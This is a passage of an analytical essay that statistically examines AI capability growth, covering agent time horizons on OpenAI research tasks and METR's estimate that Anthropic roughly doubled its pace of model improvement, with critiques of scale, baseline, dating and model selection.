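The evidence on growth is weaker. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check with METR's formula, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. In March the log-odds of success were −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones. In October they were −0.16 and −0.62. Drawing METR's curve through each pair gives these horizons:

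| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same results show growth close to the benchmark pace at 50% success and almost no growth at 80%. (The October figure at 80% happens to match Naam's, although this calculation doesn't include his adjustment.)

The two growth rates differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks. That flattened the curve, reducing its slope β from 0.69 to 0.46, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. But the agents were far below 80% on both groups of tasks, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation. If they had done slightly worse on the longer tasks in October, completing 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have risen to 24 minutes and its doubling time would have fallen to less than eight months.

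Success rates on shorter tasks, which OpenAI also groups by length, are a better basis for an 80% horizon. If those rates also show little improvement, the flattening is real. That could happen if some failures have causes unrelated to a task's length, such as a broken tool or a vague request. More capable agents would then handle longer tasks about half the time but still fail too often on short ones. Naam's 80% measure would be more relevant to a company that needs dependable work, even if the 50% horizon kept doubling.

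Naam's June-to-October comparison covers only four months, about one doubling at the benchmark pace. A twofold error, which is usual even in METR's controlled tests, could hide that doubling. Changes in the mix of tasks can also have a large effect over such a short period.

Those months were also unusual. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI tightened restrictions on the environments in which it trained models, and in August it required GPT-6 Astra to run in higher-security environments. The new restrictions may have reduced researchers' access to the best model and caused agents to fail at some tasks. Google published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

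Over a longer period, starting in August 2025, OpenAI's own version of the ECI, which includes tests the company developed, rose by 16.4 points a year, according to TechRadar. If every five points represent one doubling of the 80% horizon, that horizon would double every 3.7 months. The rough calculation from OpenAI's research tasks gives somewhat slower growth at 50% and far slower growth at 80%, so Naam may be right that real work is falling further behind. But changes in delegation could account for much of the difference in either direction.

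A company could remove that uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of past requests and running each new model on all of them. The tasks and their estimated human times would then stay the same, so any change in the success rate would come from the agents and their tools.

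## A test case: the reported doubling of Anthropic's pace

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been until October 2025. This claim rests largely on benchmark scores, unlike OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, so it depends on the choice of scale, models, dates and trend line. Talk of a speed-up had begun that spring with one model.

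### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview about 61 days later. One analyst read the jump between them as more than eight months of progress in two. Anthropic's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on AECI, the company's version of the ECI. At that pace, they would gain 9.1 points in eight months and 2.3 points in 61 days. On this reading, the jump was 6.8 points larger than expected.

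Both scores contain errors. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. For the top models of 2026 on Epoch AI's index, σ is about 1.8 points. If AECI is about as precise, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the jump was 2.7 standard deviations larger than expected. If the errors are also normally distributed, chance alone would produce an excess this large in about one step out of 260.

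But nobody chose this step in advance. It attracted attention because it was the largest of about twenty steps between Anthropic's models. If one step has a probability p of being this far above the trend, the probability that at least one of n steps is that far above it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For twenty steps, that gives 7%. (The formula treats the steps as independent, which is only roughly true, because neighbouring steps share a model.)

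Two other adjustments have opposite effects on the uncertainty. Anthropic's models are scored on many of the same tests, so some of the error is common to both scores and cancels out in the difference. But even perfectly measured models wouldn't lie exactly on a line, which adds uncertainty. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between errors where they are shared, and a typical deviation from the trend of 1.5 points where there is real scatter.

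| Assumption | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance for one given step | Chance for at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.5 points | 0.4% | 7% |
| Partly shared errors | 1.8 points | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Independent errors and real scatter | 3.3 points | 2% | 33% |
| Partly shared errors and real scatter | 2.8 points | 0.7% | 14% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. In that row, about one in seven series of twenty steps would contain a jump this large even if the pace never changed. The jump was therefore a good reason to look for a speed-up, but only weak evidence that one had happened.

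METR's chart showed nothing unusual at this point. The estimated time horizon rose from about 12 hours to "at least 16 hours", or 0.4 doublings, compared with the 0.5 that a four-month doubling time predicts. The task suite could not measure beyond 16 hours, so the chart could not have shown a much larger jump.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing credits. The data included AECI scores for internal models, records of training compute and headcount, and estimates of how efficiently Anthropic's training methods used compute, according to passages that thezvi quotes. *Twice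 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

The main statistical result is a ratio of two slopes:

R = (AECI points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimated R at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace was close to 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26, with a range from 20 to 38. Under the rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the 80% time horizon, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.4 months to 2.3. "Twice as fast" means that the line rises twice as steeply, not that Anthropic's models became twice as capable.

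METR's overall judgement is less precise. Most of the staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement also draws on interviews and internal measures, and the team did not fully agree on it.

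Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Such an assumption can change the ratio so much because R compares points at the bottom of the scale with points at the top and, as Lewis objects, capability has no settled unit. Suppose each point gained since October 2025 represented only 58% as much improvement as an earlier point. An R of 1.9 would then correspond to a real speed-up of only 1.1. The acceleration would nearly vanish, even with the models' scores and order unchanged.

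Outsiders can't settle this by repeating METR's analysis, because Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100-page report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The redacted evidence might not have settled it either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Bot Mutiny reports two other complications, neither of which bears directly on the AECI scores. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. And one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. In METR's favour, its finding does not seem to be what it expected. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15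 to 1.3 times for the year.

### One large step or a steeper line

Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier AECI trend. Fitting a line through a single step of that size can make it look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose that Anthropic's models gained a steady 13.6 points a year, plus a single step of 5.8 points in April 2026. Over the year that began in October 2025, they would gain 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount.

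The fitted line exaggerates this further. If models are spaced evenly through the year, a straight line fitted to their scores rises 22.3 points a year, or 1.6 times the old pace, because the step raises the score of every model in the second half. If the line has to start where the old trend ended, the ratio is 1.5.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document Anthropic published with the model) reported an acceleration of 1.7, according to Infobae. A single jump at Mythos Preview could account for most of that acceleration.

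The public step also coincided with the arrival of a new tier of models. Within the Sonnet tier, Epoch AI's scores rose by 13.2 points a year from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 12.0 a year from then to Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Someone who compared only Sonnet models would have concluded that Anthropic's pace had slowed slightly.

Unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time step from a lasting increase in pace. If the old pace had resumed after April, adding later models should have lowered the ratio of the new pace to the old. In the invented series, the fitted line is 1.8 times as steep as the old trend over the nine months up to July, and 1.6 times as steep over all twelve months. But adding newer models that Anthropic had not released raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

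The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. According to Brinsa, the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. But three models from about three months can't rule out a second jump. If Model 2 brought another jump and the old pace then resumed, a fitted line would still be steeper than before.

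The difference matters most for forecasts. Anthropic's models would stay about six points above the old trend after a single step, but would move another 12 points above it every year if their pace is 1.9 times the old one.

### Dates inside the company

METR needed a date other than public release for models that were never released. Brinsa calls the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in the assessment, because it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Using that date also removes the effect of public release delays, if METR used it for every model.

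Models become available internally some time after training ends, but as with public release delays, only a change in that wait affects the slope. If the wait shrank by one month over the year, 13 months of training progress would appear in 12, and a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.75. To make a constant pace look 1.9 times as fast, the wait would have to shrink by almost 11 months within a year, which is hardly possible for a company that uses its newest models in its own research.

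Mixing two kinds of date would cause a larger error. Suppose the chart plotted released models at their public release and unreleased ones at their internal debut, and that models debut internally two months before release. Twelve months of progress would then take up only ten on the chart, and correcting for this would reduce 1.9 to about 1.6. Dating errors could therefore explain some of the speed-up, but are very unlikely to explain all of it.

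### A slow baseline and a company catching up

The ratio of the new pace to the old one can also be high because the old pace was unusually slow. METR lists such a period at Anthropic, between 2023 and 2025, among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report.

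The start of the baseline matters because the whole industry sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates that change to April, so METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025 falls almost entirely after it. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Those two years include about six months before the change. If Anthropic's pace almost doubled in April 2024, as the industry's did, those months lower the two-year average by about 12%. Double that average would be about 1.8 times the pace after April 2024.

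Public scores offer a rough check on whether Anthropic was slower than its competitors. The table shows Epoch AI's index scores for three Anthropic models and for the best model from any developer on the same dates.

| Date | Anthropic model | Its ECI | Best ECI to date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 150.0 | 3.1 |
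| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0 |

Between the first two dates, Anthropic's scores rose by 13.2 points a year and the best score by 15.7. Between the last two, they rose by 22.5 and 18.0 points a year, respectively. So Anthropic's pace increased by a factor of 1.7 and the industry's by a factor of 1.15. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic falling three points behind and then regaining the lead.

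Even the factor of 1.15 may be too high, because the second period leaves out almost two months of a flat stretch that began when GPT-5 set the record in August 2025. Measured from one record to the next, the industry gained 17.7 points a year up to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, a drop of about a sixth.

The result for Anthropic depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ends one period and starts the next. Anthropic's pace would have increased by a factor of 1.3 if the model's true score were two points higher, and by a factor of 2.2 if it were two points lower. The factor varies this much because an error in this score raises one slope and lowers the other. METR's analysis uses more models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the models around October 2025 still influence both slopes.

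These figures support Naam's view that much of Anthropic's public acceleration was catching up. But they end in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the highest public score. Catching up can't explain gains after that. The scores that raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 came from models that finished training in July or later, so they are harder to dismiss as catching up.

Todd raised the same question about revenue. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold, compared with a longer-term trend of about tenfold a year. Part of that growth came from taking market share, which can't continue once a company has most of the market. Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing at its old rate once it earned most of the industry's revenue, or would slow to something like OpenAI's rate.

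### Whether other models show it

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. That is below the lower limit of METR's interval for Anthropic's models, so the choice of models matters more than the errors the interval covers.

METR gives two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) likewise reports METR's warning that Anthropic may have understated its previous progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. In that case, 1.9 is an overestimate. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If so, 1.9 may describe Anthropic well, but the comparison with other developers is misleading.

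My own table gives a similar figure by a different route.

Anthropic's recent pace of 22.5 points a year is 1.4 times that of the industry's best score, which rose 15.7 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025. The match with METR's result may be a coincidence, since METR used different models and later data. But how fast Anthropic looks depends on the comparison. Its recent pace is 1.7 times its own earlier pace and 1.4 times the industry's.

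Neither figure shows that the rest of the industry sped up. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was in line with the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since 2024. If other companies were also getting much more out of AI assistance by then, the gains had not yet changed the public trend.

Later releases will be a better test. From Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026, a pace of 26 points a year would bring Anthropic's best model to about 175 by early December, while the industry's trend would reach about 169 or 170. That six-point difference is twice the usual margin of error for a top model. But outsiders could see the difference only if Anthropic released its best model, and a restricted or delayed release would again leave the public with only part of the series.

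AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so more scores of this kind won't show whether the speed-up extends to other work. METR says it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier tasks has been slower. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure. METR says it might instead be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

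Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks probably rose. The increase still appears when later models are added, and no plausible dating error would remove it. Its size is much less certain, because changing the scale, changing the baseline or including other developers can each lower the estimate to 1.4 or less.

### What could have caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase would be 0.8 times the old pace. Without that additional help from AI, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

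METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, when the measured acceleration begins. AI assistance may therefore have sustained and increased a speed-up that something else started.

According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

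In informal Slack polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the company's overall pace.

Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as useful and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. Under every model, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

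In a simple model of this type, research output is proportional to code raised to the power s, where s is the importance of coding, and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^s. Output doubles if s is one third and rises by about half if s is one fifth. If agents also write longer code for the same job, the effective increase in code is less than eightfold and the gain is smaller.

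Higher researcher productivity alone speeds up a company's model development by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. If progress depended equally on research work and on compute for experiments, doubling only the research work would multiply the pace by √2, or about 1.4. Doubling the pace would then require four times as much research work, or an increase in both research work and compute.

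METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in other inputs, such as staff, data and the compute used for experiments. METR started from the view that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute. Such an acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in those other inputs.

METR may therefore be closer than it seems to the economists Imas and Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. A company that runs thousands of coding agents pays for the compute they use. Both views could be right about the same agents, because that money is an input in an analysis of spending, while METR counts the resulting research as a contribution from AI.

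If the agents' work simply reflects higher spending, the speed-up should fade when spending growth slows, but if better models do more research per dollar, it could continue on a constant budget. Records of how much Anthropic spent on agents, and how much useful research each dollar bought, would help show which explanation is right. METR saw data on the company's spending on agents, but readers can't see enough of its evidence to make the comparison themselves.

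On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company planned to publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing "in the coming weeks". The analysis would include where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

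The exact figure matters for that policy. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. With an uncertainty as wide as METR's range of 1.3 to 3, no one can tell whether the speed-up is above or below two. If Anthropic published each model's AECI score and internal date, outsiders could at least refit the trend without Mythos Preview or from a different starting month.
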